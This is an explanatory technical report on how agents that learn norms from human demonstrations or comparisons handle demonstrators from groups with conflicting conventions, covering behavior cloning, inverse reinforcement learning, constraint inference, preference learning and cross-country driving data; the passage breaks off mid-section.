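# Whose behavior defines the norm when an AI agent learns from people of different cultures and groups

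## What does an agent learn when it learns norms from demonstrations?

Learning from demonstration is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent (a robot, a self-driving car, a piece of software) learns how to behave from records of people, called demonstrators, doing a task. Engineers use these methods when they cannot write the right behavior down as rules, and social norms are a typical case. Most people pass a stranger in a corridor without trouble, but few could say how much room they leave or how they choose a side. Demonstrators from different places, or from different groups in one place, do not all follow the same norms, and the agent has to act despite these differences.

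Suppose a delivery robot learned from walkers in two cities, one where people keep left on the sidewalk and one where they keep right. When a pedestrian comes toward it in a corridor, the robot has to rely on training data in which about half of the encounters went left and half went right, with no record of which city each came from.

Existing datasets come close to this. *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 29.35 hours of recordings from robots that people steered through crowds at eight sites in five countries. It describes walkers in the United States, Spain and Germany as keeping right and walkers in Singapore and Japan as keeping left. Summed by site, the recordings are split almost evenly, with 15.4 hours from keep-left countries and 13.9 from keep-right ones. Overhead cameras at seven of the sites also tracked pedestrians, but about 81 percent of those some 72,000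 tracks come from keep-left countries. The dataset keeps each site in its own folder, so the data is labeled by site, but an engineer who combines all the folders into one training run discards that label.

### Norms and conventions

A norm is a pattern of behavior that members of a group follow and expect of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people conform to a norm because they believe that others conform and that others think one ought to. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is common but isn't a norm in this sense, since nobody does it because the neighbors do. A norm can also exist when nobody is seen following it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. That makes sense only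 if a norm of sharing was in force, yet an observer would have seen no sharing. Demonstrations show only behavior, so an agent has to infer whatever it learns about expectations.

A convention is a norm that works because others follow it too, and a different norm would have worked just as well. Most philosophers start from David Lewis's 1969 analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes his view that a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. On this view, everyone conforms and expects others to conform, everyone prefers general conformity as long as nearly everyone else conforms, and people would have had the same preference for some other pattern if they had settled on that one instead.

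The robot and the pedestrian face a problem of this kind. Each can keep to their own left or their own right. They pass if they make the same choice and end up face to face if they don't. A smooth pass scores 1 for each and a blocked one scores 0. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the same payoffs for Lewis's game, with the side of the road as its example. The bottom row, which is not in that paper, is for a robot that compromises by keeping to the middle.

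| Robot's payoff, pedestrian's payoff | Pedestrian keeps left | Pedestrian keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Robot keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Robot holds the middle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two cells in the table have the full payoff of 1, so neither is better than the other. Suppose the robot never holds the middle, keeps left with probability *p*, and meets a pedestrian who keeps left with probability *q*. Its expected payoff is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This equals *p* in the keep-left city, where *q* is 1, and 1 − *p* in the keep-right city, where *q* is 0. A robot that tosses a coin therefore scores one half in both cities. A robot that always keeps left scores 1 in one city and 0 in the other, so it has the same average, but all of the loss falls on one city. A robot that holds the middle scores 0 in both. The midpoint between two groups' habits may be tolerable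 to both for a quantity like room temperature, but here it scores lower on average than following either group's convention.

Those zeros arise when both parties choose at once and neither can tell what the other will do. A signal that both can see, such as a traffic light at an intersection, changes the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which two diners want to meet but prefer different restaurants. In the equilibrium where they randomize separately, each expects a payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 a diner gets from meeting at the restaurant they like less. If both instead let a single coin toss pick the restaurant, each expects 3/2.

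A robot can also signal which side it will take instead of relying on a convention. In the hallway experiment of *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), 69 percent of encounters between a person and a robot settled on the same side, so a convention was at work. But the robot that coordinated best picked its side at random and showed it early, going against the convention in about half of its encounters. Two kinds of robot that signaled no side left the choice to the person and mostly ended up on the conventional side, yet people rated them lowest. So breaking a walking convention causes little trouble when the other person has time to notice.

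Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, studied how pedestrians come to favor one side when passing each other. Forty people in Bordeaux walked a narrow corridor alone, past someone standing still, or toward someone walking. They showed a slight preference for passing on the right when the other person stood still, and a much clearer one when both were moving. The researchers interpret this preference as a self-reinforcing convention, because each person benefits from choosing the side that most others choose. On this account, different regions can settle on different sides because the two sides start out equal. The convention doesn't simply copy the rule for cars, since observers have found people walking on the right in parts of Great Britain, where cars drive on the left.

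The walkers may share an expectation about where others will go more than a habit of leaning one way. *A Microscopic "Social Norm" Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density* (Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda, 2012) tested this on pedestrian tracks from an underground passage in Osaka, where people walk on the left and tend to overtake on the right. A simulated walker with a plain leftward bias dodged oncoming people correctly but overtook on the wrong side. A simulated walker that expected the other person to keep left did both correctly with one rule. In the better of the two collision-avoidance models tested, the misfit to the recorded crowd fell from 0.059 with no norm to 0.037 with the plain bias and 0.032 with the expectation. The improvement from bias to expectation is small, and Zanlungo and his colleagues doubt that overtaking was the main factor in that passage. Still,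 an agent can learn to dodge left as people do and miss the expectation that also explains how they overtake.

### Three ways to learn from demonstrations

All the standard methods describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, which for the robot includes its position, its speed, the walls and the people nearby. The agent takes an action, such as steering a little to the left. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

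Behavior cloning is the most direct method. Its input is a set *D* of state–action pairs from the demonstrations, its output is a policy, and it needs nothing else:

$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

The formula selects the policy π that makes the demonstrators' actions *a* in states *s* as probable as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same technique that trains a program to label photographs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that small prediction errors can cascade, since each one takes the agent further from the demonstrators' path, and that a copied policy is hard to move to an environment with different dynamics. A further limit for learning norms is that the formula does not represent why anyone steered left.

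Inverse reinforcement learning goes after the why. Its inputs are the demonstrated trajectories and a model or simulator of the environment, and its output is a reward function that would make the demonstrated behavior a good choice. The best-known version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, rests on a formula for the probability of a trajectory τ:

$$P(\tau)\propto \exp\big(r(\tau)\big)$$

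Here *r*(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, and the algorithm searches for the reward function under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. Suppose there are only two ways around a pedestrian, with total rewards of 10 and 9. The formula gives the better one a probability of about 73 percent and the other about 27 percent, so the model allows for occasional poor choices. This simple form suits environments where actions have predictable effects. Where outcomes are partly random, the same exponential rule applies to each action in turn. Researchers in robot navigation have long written norms as weighted terms in a cost function. *SoGuDiff* (2026) notes that researchers can set these weights by hand or recover them from demonstrations with inverse reinforcement learning.

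Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts from the idea that people pursue a goal within limits. A constraint is such a limit, either a forbidden state or action or a cap on expected cost. An agent that already knows its constraint solves this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \epsilon$$

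The agent maximizes expected reward, discounted by γ, while keeping the expected cost *c* within a budget ε. The inverse method infers the cost function from the demonstrations, the environment and the reward, which it assumes is known. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the budget with a limit of three units of energy. A hard constraint forbids any trip from using more than three units, while a soft constraint requires only that trips use no more than three on average, so some may go over.

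The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the best policy under its current constraints, then raises the cost of what that policy does but the demonstrators avoid. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) formulates the second step as a search for the cost function with the widest gap between the policy's cost and the demonstrators' cost. If the delivery robot's shortest route runs along the right-hand wall and walkers in the keep-left city never use that side, the algorithm learns to forbid the right-hand side.

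Many different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. A region that nobody entered may have been off limits or merely out of the way. One common remedy, which Liu and colleagues trace to Scobee and Sastry (2020), is to look for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains why demonstrators gave up reward they could have had. A detour is good evidence of a constraint, but a region that nobody had reason to enter provides very weak evidence of one.

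An agent can store a norm as a constraint or as a penalty inside the reward. Both fit the training data equally well, but they can lead to very different behavior elsewhere, because an agent with the penalty breaks the norm whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty. Liu and colleagues show this with two routes. The short route earns 10 but passes through a spot that demonstrators avoid, and the longer route, which they all take, earns 9. Their choice could be explained by a prohibition on the spot or by a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the short route's reward to 8.5. If the agent is then moved to a place where the longer route earns only 8, it still takes that route under the prohibition, but under the penalty it takes the short route, which earns 8.5.

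### One reward, one set of constraints

Each formula contains a single unknown for the whole dataset: one policy in behavior cloning, one reward in inverse reinforcement learning, one cost function in inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The standard methods therefore assume that all demonstrators follow one reward and one set of constraints. Researchers have extended these methods to handle several kinds of demonstrator, including with mixture models that estimate hidden types. When the assumption fails, the standard methods still return a result, which may be an average, a random choice between behaviors, or no constraint at all.

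Demonstrators can differ for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different response.

One reason demonstrations differ is that people make mistakes, such as misjudging a gap or steering a robot clumsily. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes that every demonstrator is imperfect, turns each one's shortfall into a condition on the reward, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the conditions. Adding demonstrators narrows the set of possible rewards, which helps if a single true reward lies behind all the demonstrations. If two demonstrators follow opposite conventions, there may be no such reward.

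People also want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes drivers who are subject to the same speed limits and lane boundaries but range from aggressive to cautious, and who may prefer the shortest route or a scenic one. Its algorithm, tested in a simulated grid world, clusters trajectories and learns separate reward weights for each cluster but one set of constraints for everyone. It cannot represent groups with different constraints, so a difference in norms would have to appear as a difference in preferences or distort the shared constraints.

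Demonstrations can also differ because the demonstrators follow different norms. A walker who keeps left in one city and a walker who keeps right in another may be equally skilled and headed for the same kind of place. If the norm is a pure convention, they may even have the same reward, since both want to avoid a collision and differ only in what they expect oncoming pedestrians to do. A learner with a separate model of how pedestrians move in each city could in principle explain both walkers with one reward. A learner that merges the two cities into one model loses the local expectations that made each walker's choice sensible.

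A single trajectory seldom shows why a person moved as they did. Suppose a person steering a robot in Singapore passes someone on the right. The operator may have reacted late, been heading for a door on that side, or followed a habit from growing up in Spain, and the robot's path would be the same in each case. A walk through an empty corridor reveals even less, because the passing convention shows only where people have to adjust to one another. Moussaïd and colleagues found that pedestrians spread almost uniformly across a street when traffic was light.

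A single encounter is weak evidence of which group a walker comes from. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* cites a French corridor experiment in which 81 percent of participants passed on the right. If a keep-left population mirrored this one exactly, and a walker were equally likely to come from either, one pass on the left would favor the keep-left group by only about 4 to 1. Three independent passes on the left by the same walker would favor it by nearly 80 to 1. But that calculation needs records that identify the walker, and the passes must be independent. If the walker's office is on the left side of the corridor, three passes in the same place aren't independent evidence of a norm, because the office's location could explain them all.

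Seeing demonstrations in varied settings helps an agent tell norms from slips and preferences more than seeing the same setting repeatedly. Slips should show no consistent pattern, and a preference for a door should disappear when the destination changes. A norm should persist when the destination changes and also appear in the behavior of other group members. Bystanders' reactions can help too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, social sanctions and pressure typically keep norm-governed behavior in place, so a glare or a muttered complaint can help the agent tell a broken norm from an unusual errand. The three formulas above score only what the demonstrator did, and they include a glare, if at all, only as part of the state.

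## What comes out when conflicting conventions are pooled?

Pooling means training one model on demonstrations from several groups without labels showing which group each one came from. When the groups follow different norms, no single behavior fits all the data, and the outcome depends on the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. An engineer who chooses an objective is therefore also choosing a kind of voting rule, probably without meaning to.

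### Squared error

Take two invented groups of demonstrators, equal in number. People in one keep 0.6 meters from a stranger, and people in the other keep 1.2 meters. A model that predicts a single distance *x*, with a penalty equal to the square of its error, minimizes

$$L(x)=\tfrac12(x-0.6)^2+\tfrac12(x-1.2)^2$$

The slope of this curve is 2*x* − 1.8, which is zero at *x* = 0.9, so the model keeps 0.9 meters from everyone, a distance nobody in the data kept. If the groups differ in size, the same calculation gives the weighted mean. For example, if 70 percent of the data came from the 0.6-meter group, the model would keep 0.78 meters.

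Suppose instead that the invented groups differ in which side they choose. Half pass half a meter to the left of an oncoming person (−0.5), and half pass half a meter to the right (+0.5). Training minimizes the average squared error, so the robot learns the mean, 0, and drives straight at the person. The error there is 0.25, compared with 0.5 at either −0.5 or +0.5, where half the data is a full meter away. If 70% pass on the left, the robot moves only 20 centimeters to the left of the person's midline and still hits them. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't change these results.

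Behavior cloning maximizes the probability of the demonstrated actions, which is equivalent to minimizing squared error when the policy is a bell curve of fixed width around one predicted action. If training also fits the width, the curve for the 50/50 data peaks straight ahead and has a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, so about 38 percent of the actions drawn from it pass within 25 centimeters of the person's midline.

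Robots have failed in this way. In an experiment from *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block past an obstacle after 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right. With behavior cloning, the robot pushed the block straight ahead. *ABC* (2022) reports the same failure for a simulated agent that could head for either of two corners, with 1,000 demonstrations of each. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) used four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. A model that predicted a single route averaged the valid ones and never succeeded on any of the tasks. It also never succeeded with a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways.

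*Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict all this. The researchers trained a robot on 11 hours of recordings from a crowded university campus and doubled the data by mirroring every scene, so a demonstrator who passed a standing person on the left also appeared passing on the right. The full system, which first chooses among left, straight and right, succeeded in 98.1 percent of simulated episodes. A version that predicted steering as a continuous number still succeeded in 93.5 percent, though the researchers had expected it to do worse. It probably did well because mirroring flips the people along with the robot. Someone standing slightly to the robot's right in the recording stands slightly to its left in the copy, so the model can distinguish the two scenes and has little to average. The conflict remains only where the scene is nearly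 symmetric, as when a person comes straight at the robot.

Doubling the data with mirrored copies also erases any preference the campus walkers had for one side. Their tests could not have detected this loss, because the simulated pedestrians followed a standard collision-avoidance formula instead of any city's habits, and a robot that had lost the local convention would do no worse among them. Engineers also have a good reason to keep mirroring, since it was among the three changes that helped most.

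### Absolute error

Training on the absolute size of the error gives the median instead of the mean. If the model's distance is between 0.6 and 1.2 meters, moving it one centimeter toward 0.6 reduces the error by a centimeter for everyone in the 0.6-meter group and increases it by a centimeter for everyone in the other. The total error therefore falls whenever the 0.6-meter group is larger, however slightly, and keeps falling until the model reaches 0.6. If one group has 51 percent of the data, the model learns that group's distance exactly, and the other 49 percent has no influence. If the groups are equal, every distance from 0.6 to 1.2 has the same loss, and the result depends on accidents of training.

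This is an improvement for passing sides, since the robot at least picks a side that people use. But it picks the same side in both cities, and it switches to the other side if the chosen side's share of the data drops from 51 percent to 49 percent.

Members of a real group also differ among themselves, and then the minority keeps some influence. Suppose left-passers make up 51 percent of the invented data and their distances are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 meters. The pooled median is about 0.31 meters to the left, so the robot passes on the majority's side, but the minority's data bring it closer to the pedestrian than almost any left-passer goes.

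### Reproducing the whole distribution

A richer model predicts a probability for every action instead of one best action. Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into actions, are a popular example. If 70 percent of the invented demonstrators pass on the left and 30 percent on the right, a well-trained model of this kind passes on the left 70 percent of the time, and every action it takes is one that some demonstrator took.

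The trouble starts when the agent draws more than once. Suppose that one encounter involves three choices of side and that the model draws each independently. It keeps to one side throughout with probability

$$0.7^3+0.3^3=0.343+0.027=0.37$$

In the other 63 percent of encounters, the agent changes sides at least once, which no demonstrator did. In the keep-right city, it would keep right throughout in fewer than 3 encounters out of 100.

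In practice the draws are rarely that independent. Once the robot has moved 20 centimeters to the left, most recordings that resemble its situation come from left-passers, and a good model keeps going left. The dithering should be worst at the start, when the two are still face to face and the pedestrian is trying to guess where the robot will go. Many current policies also predict a short sequence of future actions at once, which Datres and colleagues note makes behavior more coherent over time. This stops the dithering but gives the robot no information about which city it is in. A robot that draws one side per encounter still breaks the convention in 30 percent of its encounters in the keep-left city and 70 percent in the keep-right city. An agent that always takes the most probable action is consistent, but it always follows the majority.

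Getting a model to reproduce the distribution is also hard. A generator that turns noise into actions smoothly must also produce actions between left and right, so some samples land where nobody went. One generator that Datres and colleagues tested succeeded in 100 percent of runs on the task with two routes and 99 percent on the task with four. On the two tasks with 16 routes, it produced nearly every route but succeeded in only 47 and 41 percent of runs.

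Another kind of model has a hidden code that can stand for "left" or "right," along with a penalty on how much information the code carries about the action. If the penalty is too strong, the code carries no information and the model behaves as if it had no code. The analysis by Datres and colleagues suggests that the default penalty in ACT, a robot-learning method, is strong enough to make this likely. So a model that could represent both conventions may end up representing only one, or neither.

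Such a collapse doesn't have to follow the proportions of the data. In *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019) trained a simulated arm on 600 demonstrations for each of four targets, without labeling the demonstrations by target. In 400 trials, the arm trained with behavior cloning reached one target 98 times and the others 18, 11 and 6 times.

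### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can average conflicting groups too, but what it averages is features, which are numbers that describe a trajectory, such as how far to the left or right of a pedestrian it passes. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* sets out, training adjusts the weights *w* until the model's average features match those of the demonstrators:

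$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(\tau_i)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid w)\,\phi(\tau)$$

The left side is the average over the *N* demonstrated trajectories, and the right side is the expected average under the model. Suppose the only feature is the signed offset, and the robot can choose −0.5, 0 or +0.5 meters. If the invented groups are equal in size, the demonstrators' average is 0. A weight of 0 matches that average, but it makes all three options equally probable, including the head-on offset of 0.

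Adding a feature for distance from the pedestrian, regardless of side, fixes part of this problem. Its value is 0.5 for every demonstrator, so its weight grows until the middle option has almost no probability. The learned reward now penalizes collisions but is the same for both sides. Both groups may want exactly that, but the robot can't use this reward to determine which side the person in front of it expects.

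With a 70/30 split, the model has to give the left side a probability of 0.7. Under the exponential rule, this takes a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An agent that maximizes the reward goes left every time in both cities, unless something outweighs that difference, such as a shortcut worth one extra point. Pooling has therefore turned two firm conventions into a weak preference for the left. If everyone in the data had kept left, the difference would have grown until some technical limit stopped it.

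### Hard constraints

Methods that infer hard constraints don't average at all. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward and search for the prohibitions *C* that make the demonstrations *D* most probable:

$$P(D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\tau\in D}e^{r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau\text{ obeys }C]$$

Here *Z*(*C*) is the sum of *e*^*r*(τ) over every trajectory that the prohibitions still allow. Forbidding an attractive trajectory that nobody took makes *Z*(*C*) smaller and the demonstrations more probable. The last factor is 1 if a trajectory obeys the prohibitions and 0 if it doesn't. The formula multiplies these factors together, so a single violation anywhere in the data makes the whole probability zero.

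In an invented example, the direct path across a courtyard has a reward of 10 and the path around it has a reward of 9. Ten walkers from one group all go around, because people there don't cross the courtyard. If crossing is allowed, each walker has a 0.27 probability of going around, and the probability that all ten do is about 2 in a million. If crossing is prohibited, everyone has to go around, so the probability is 1. The data therefore favors a prohibition by about 500,000 to 1. Then one visitor from another group walks across. That would be impossible under a prohibition, so the algorithm has to conclude that crossing is allowed, and even a thousand more walkers going around would not change that conclusion.

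On pooled data, this kind of algorithm can forbid only what no member of any group did. Once the data includes walkers from both the keep-left city and the keep-right city, the algorithm learns neither city's ban. If one group prohibits something and another doesn't, a single trajectory from the permissive group that breaks the prohibition is enough to keep the algorithm from learning it. Scobee and Sastry say that every demonstration must respect a constraint for the algorithm to learn it, and they hoped later work would relax this requirement. They had in mind data that mixes successful and failed attempts, but the algorithm treats a mistake and a different norm the same way.

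Pooling can also help here, because these methods sometimes forbid places that people merely happened not to visit. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Their algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three spots outside it as forbidden. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* reports similar errors on tiles that neither of its two types of simulated demonstrator had visited. Walkers from another group might have crossed some of those places, which would have removed the false prohibitions. But their walks could also remove real prohibitions, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases.

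A soft constraint limits only an average, so it weakens gradually instead. If 30 percent of the pooled walkers cross the courtyard, a limit fitted to their average allows crossings on 30 percent of trips. An agent that gains a point by crossing will use the whole allowance, even among people who never cross.

### Comparisons by labelers

An agent can also learn from labelers, people who compare behaviors instead of performing them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, works like this. Labelers see two responses and choose the better one, and a reward model learns a score *u* for each response. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns scores into probabilities:

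$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what this model learns when labelers disagree and the data doesn't show who they are. It ranks the options by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average share of wins against all the options:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

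Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of comparisons in which *a* beats *b*, and an option counts as winning half the time against itself. The theorem holds for a reason similar to the feature matching above. At the best fit, each option's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite, so an option with more wins gets a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often.

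Their proofs include an example with three options, which can stand for three ways a robot receptionist might greet a visitor: by first name, by title, or with a silent nod. From best to worst, 60 percent of labelers rank them first name, title, nod. Another 30 percent rank them title, nod, first name, and the last 10 percent rank them nod, title, first name.

| Greeting | Against first name | Against title | Against nod | Borda count |
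|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Title | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Nod | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The reward model ranks the title first, even though 60 percent of labelers prefer the first name to either alternative. The first name also has the highest average value in the example (6, against 2.8 for the title and 2 for the nod) because the majority likes it so much.

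Without the nod, which only 10 percent rank first, the first name beats the title by 0.55 to 0.45. So whether the robot learns to prefer the first name or the title depends on whether an engineer happened to include the nod. The majority could also make the first name win by falsely claiming to prefer the nod to the title, which would lower the title's count to 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count gives labelers this kind of incentive to lie.

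Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while for the poorer minority the information determines whether they can afford college. Training on comparisons would favor the majority. Training on numerical ratings with squared error would average the benefits and could favor the minority. A better algorithm can't fully fix this, because people can make the same comparisons with very different strengths of feeling. If half the labelers prefer *b* to *a* by 3 points and the other half prefer *a* by 1, *b* is better on average. If the margins are 1 and 3 instead, *a* is better, but the comparisons are evenly split in both cases.

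They also measured the effect of pooling on a real dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. On prompts written to trick a chatbot, a reward model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful response higher 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for one trained on the helpfulness half and 25.1 percent for one trained on both. The two halves reflect different instructions to labelers, not different cultures, but the model has no information about either kind of difference.

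### Who loses

The table compares the objectives on the same invented data, in which 70 percent of demonstrators or labelers come from a keep-left city and 30 percent from a keep-right city.

| Objective | Result | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Passes 20 cm left of the person's midline and collides | Both cities |
| Absolute error | Always goes left | The keep-right city |
| Whole distribution, three draws per encounter | Keeps to one side in 37% of encounters | Both, the keep-right city more |
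| Whole distribution, one draw per encounter | Goes left in 70% of encounters | The keep-right city in 70% of encounters, the keep-left city in 30% |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, linear reward | Mild preference for the left | The keep-right city, and the keep-left city whenever a shortcut is worth more |
| Hard-constraint inference | Forbids neither side | Any group with a prohibition that others don't share, whatever its size |
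| Pairwise comparisons | Left scores higher if left and right are the only options | The keep-right city; with more options, sometimes the majority |

### When averaging is harmless

Averaging does little harm when everyone finds the middle acceptable. A robot that keeps 0.9 meters from strangers may bother nobody. Even then, the mean is the best compromise only if discomfort grows with the square of the gap between the robot's distance and a person's own norm. People used to 1.2 meters might feel crowded at anything under a meter, while people used to 0.6 meters hardly notice the extra room. 1.2 meters would then be a better compromise than 0.9, but recordings of how far apart people stand wouldn't show that.

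Averaging is also fine when people differ only by accident, since slips in opposite directions cancel out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons. If the random variation in how labelers value each option is independent and follows the same pattern for every option, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. This condition holds when labelers are equally careless about everything, but not when two groups have opposite views about first names, because their disagreement is concentrated on particular greetings.

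Ignoring one of two behaviors can also be harmless. In Datres and colleagues' tissue-grasping task, one model learned only one grasp and still succeeded 85 percent of the time, because either grasp works. When the behaviors are conflicting conventions, however, the agent has to use the one the other person expects.

An engineer can check how many different behaviors would be averaged together. Datres and colleagues gather moments when demonstrators were in similar situations, cluster what they did next, and count the clusters. On five standard simulated benchmarks, the count averaged between 1.0 and 1.2, and plain regression did about as well as the richer models. On the tissue data, the count reached 2.3 when the researchers looked further ahead, and regression failed completely there.

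For norms, though, an average over a whole dataset can make a conflict look negligible. In 73 percent of the campus data that Han and colleagues collected, the robot was just following its planned path. Suppose two groups behaved identically except in head-on encounters, which made up 2 percent of the recordings. The average count would be only 1.02, but a robot trained with squared error would still drive straight at people in those encounters.

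## How different is driving between places, and do learned driving policies transfer?

Driving is a good test of how much the pooling problem matters in practice, because researchers have recorded it in several countries and companies now move trained systems from one country to another. A policy that works in Boston may fail in Singapore because it breaks a local norm or because the lanes are narrower, and a better map would help only with the lanes.

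### Law, road layout, traffic and custom

Driving differs between places for at least four reasons, and an engineer would look for each in a different source.

Traffic law sets which side people drive on, what a sign requires and whether a driver may turn at a red light. Governments publish these laws, so some planners use the local driver's handbook, and some driving models take their location as an input. Road layout includes lane widths, bends and the shape of intersections, and a detailed map records most of it.

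Traffic density comes from road sensors or aerial photographs. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) fitted a density distribution to each of three cities in nuPlan, a large public set of driving recordings. These distributions have averages of a little over 0.8 vehicles per kilometer of lane in Boston and Pittsburgh and about 0.45 in Singapore. All the Singapore recordings come from one district, so that figure describes the district more than the whole city.

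Informal customs are the hardest differences to look up. In Pittsburgh, when a traffic light turns green, drivers going straight often let the first oncoming car turn left ahead of them. The law gives the cars going straight the right of way, so a planner that followed the traffic code would not predict this "Pittsburgh left," and maps don't show it. A self-driving car that hasn't learned the custom may pull away at the green light and risk hitting a turning car. One trained in Pittsburgh may turn left elsewhere in front of oncoming drivers who don't intend to wait. Whether an agent can learn customs that break the law, such as rolling through stop signs, is a separate question from whether it should copy them.

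The same measurement can have different causes. Drivers may leave a short gap to the car ahead because it is the local custom or because they are stuck in a traffic jam.

### Measured differences

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define driving culture as an informal, collective pattern of behavior that goes beyond traffic regulations. They looked for it in highway recordings from Germany, China and the United States. Speeds in the German data mostly range from 15 to 45 meters per second (54 to 162 kilometers per hour). The researchers sorted the Chinese drivers into thirds by speed and acceleration, which averaged 2.3, 6.7 and 15.1 meters per second from slowest to fastest. The American thirds averaged 3.1, 7.7 and 12.8.

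A car that averages 2.3 meters per second (about 8 kilometers per hour) on a highway is in a traffic jam. The Chinese dataset comes from a paper about systems that drive in congestion. Lu and colleagues call the slowest third of drivers "conservative" and the fastest third "aggressive," but a driver in a jam may be unable to go faster. These figures show that the three datasets differ a great deal, but they provide little evidence about whether German and Chinese drivers would behave differently on the same road in the same traffic.

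A comparison of two roundabouts comes closer to holding the conditions fixed. In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied pairs of cars, one entering and one already inside, at an American and a German roundabout that both had yield signs at every entrance. They modeled each driver's reward as a weighted sum of three terms. "Egoism" covers the driver's own speed, comfort and safety. "Courtesy" rewards leaving the other driver's plans undisturbed, and "confidence" rewards actions that make the other driver's response easy to predict. An algorithm estimated the weights from each recorded path and tracked which term dominated.

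The mix was similar in the two countries for drivers already inside the roundabout. Among drivers entering it, courtesy dominated 31.0 percent of the time in the US and 14.4 percent in Germany, while confidence dominated 38.2 percent of the time in the US and 50.6 percent in Germany. This difference could matter to others on the road, because in simulations a purely confident car stayed 5.7 meters from the other car on average, compared with 10.3 meters for a purely courteous one. The countries may differ at the entrance because drivers there have to judge whether a gap is large enough, while those inside have the right of way.

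But the comparison includes only 25 American pairs and 26 German ones. If each pair counted as one yes-or-no observation of courtesy, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 percentage points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. The comparison also uses only one roundabout per country, so a difference in curvature or visibility could produce the gap. Signs seem to matter just as much. At a second American roundabout, with stop signs at every entrance, courtesy dominated among entering drivers 49 percent of the time, 18 points more than at the American roundabout with yield signs. The data show that drivers at the two sites compared behaved alike once inside the roundabout and may have differed as they entered. This is a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that driving preferences vary significantly between cultures.

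### Refitting a German model for China and the United States

Data-light inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, is meant for countries where engineers have little local data. It assumes that driving splits into an "archetype" that all drivers share and a "culture" that varies. Each is a list of 12 numbers, and together they give the value of an action:

$$Q(s,a)=\Psi(s,a)^{\top}w$$

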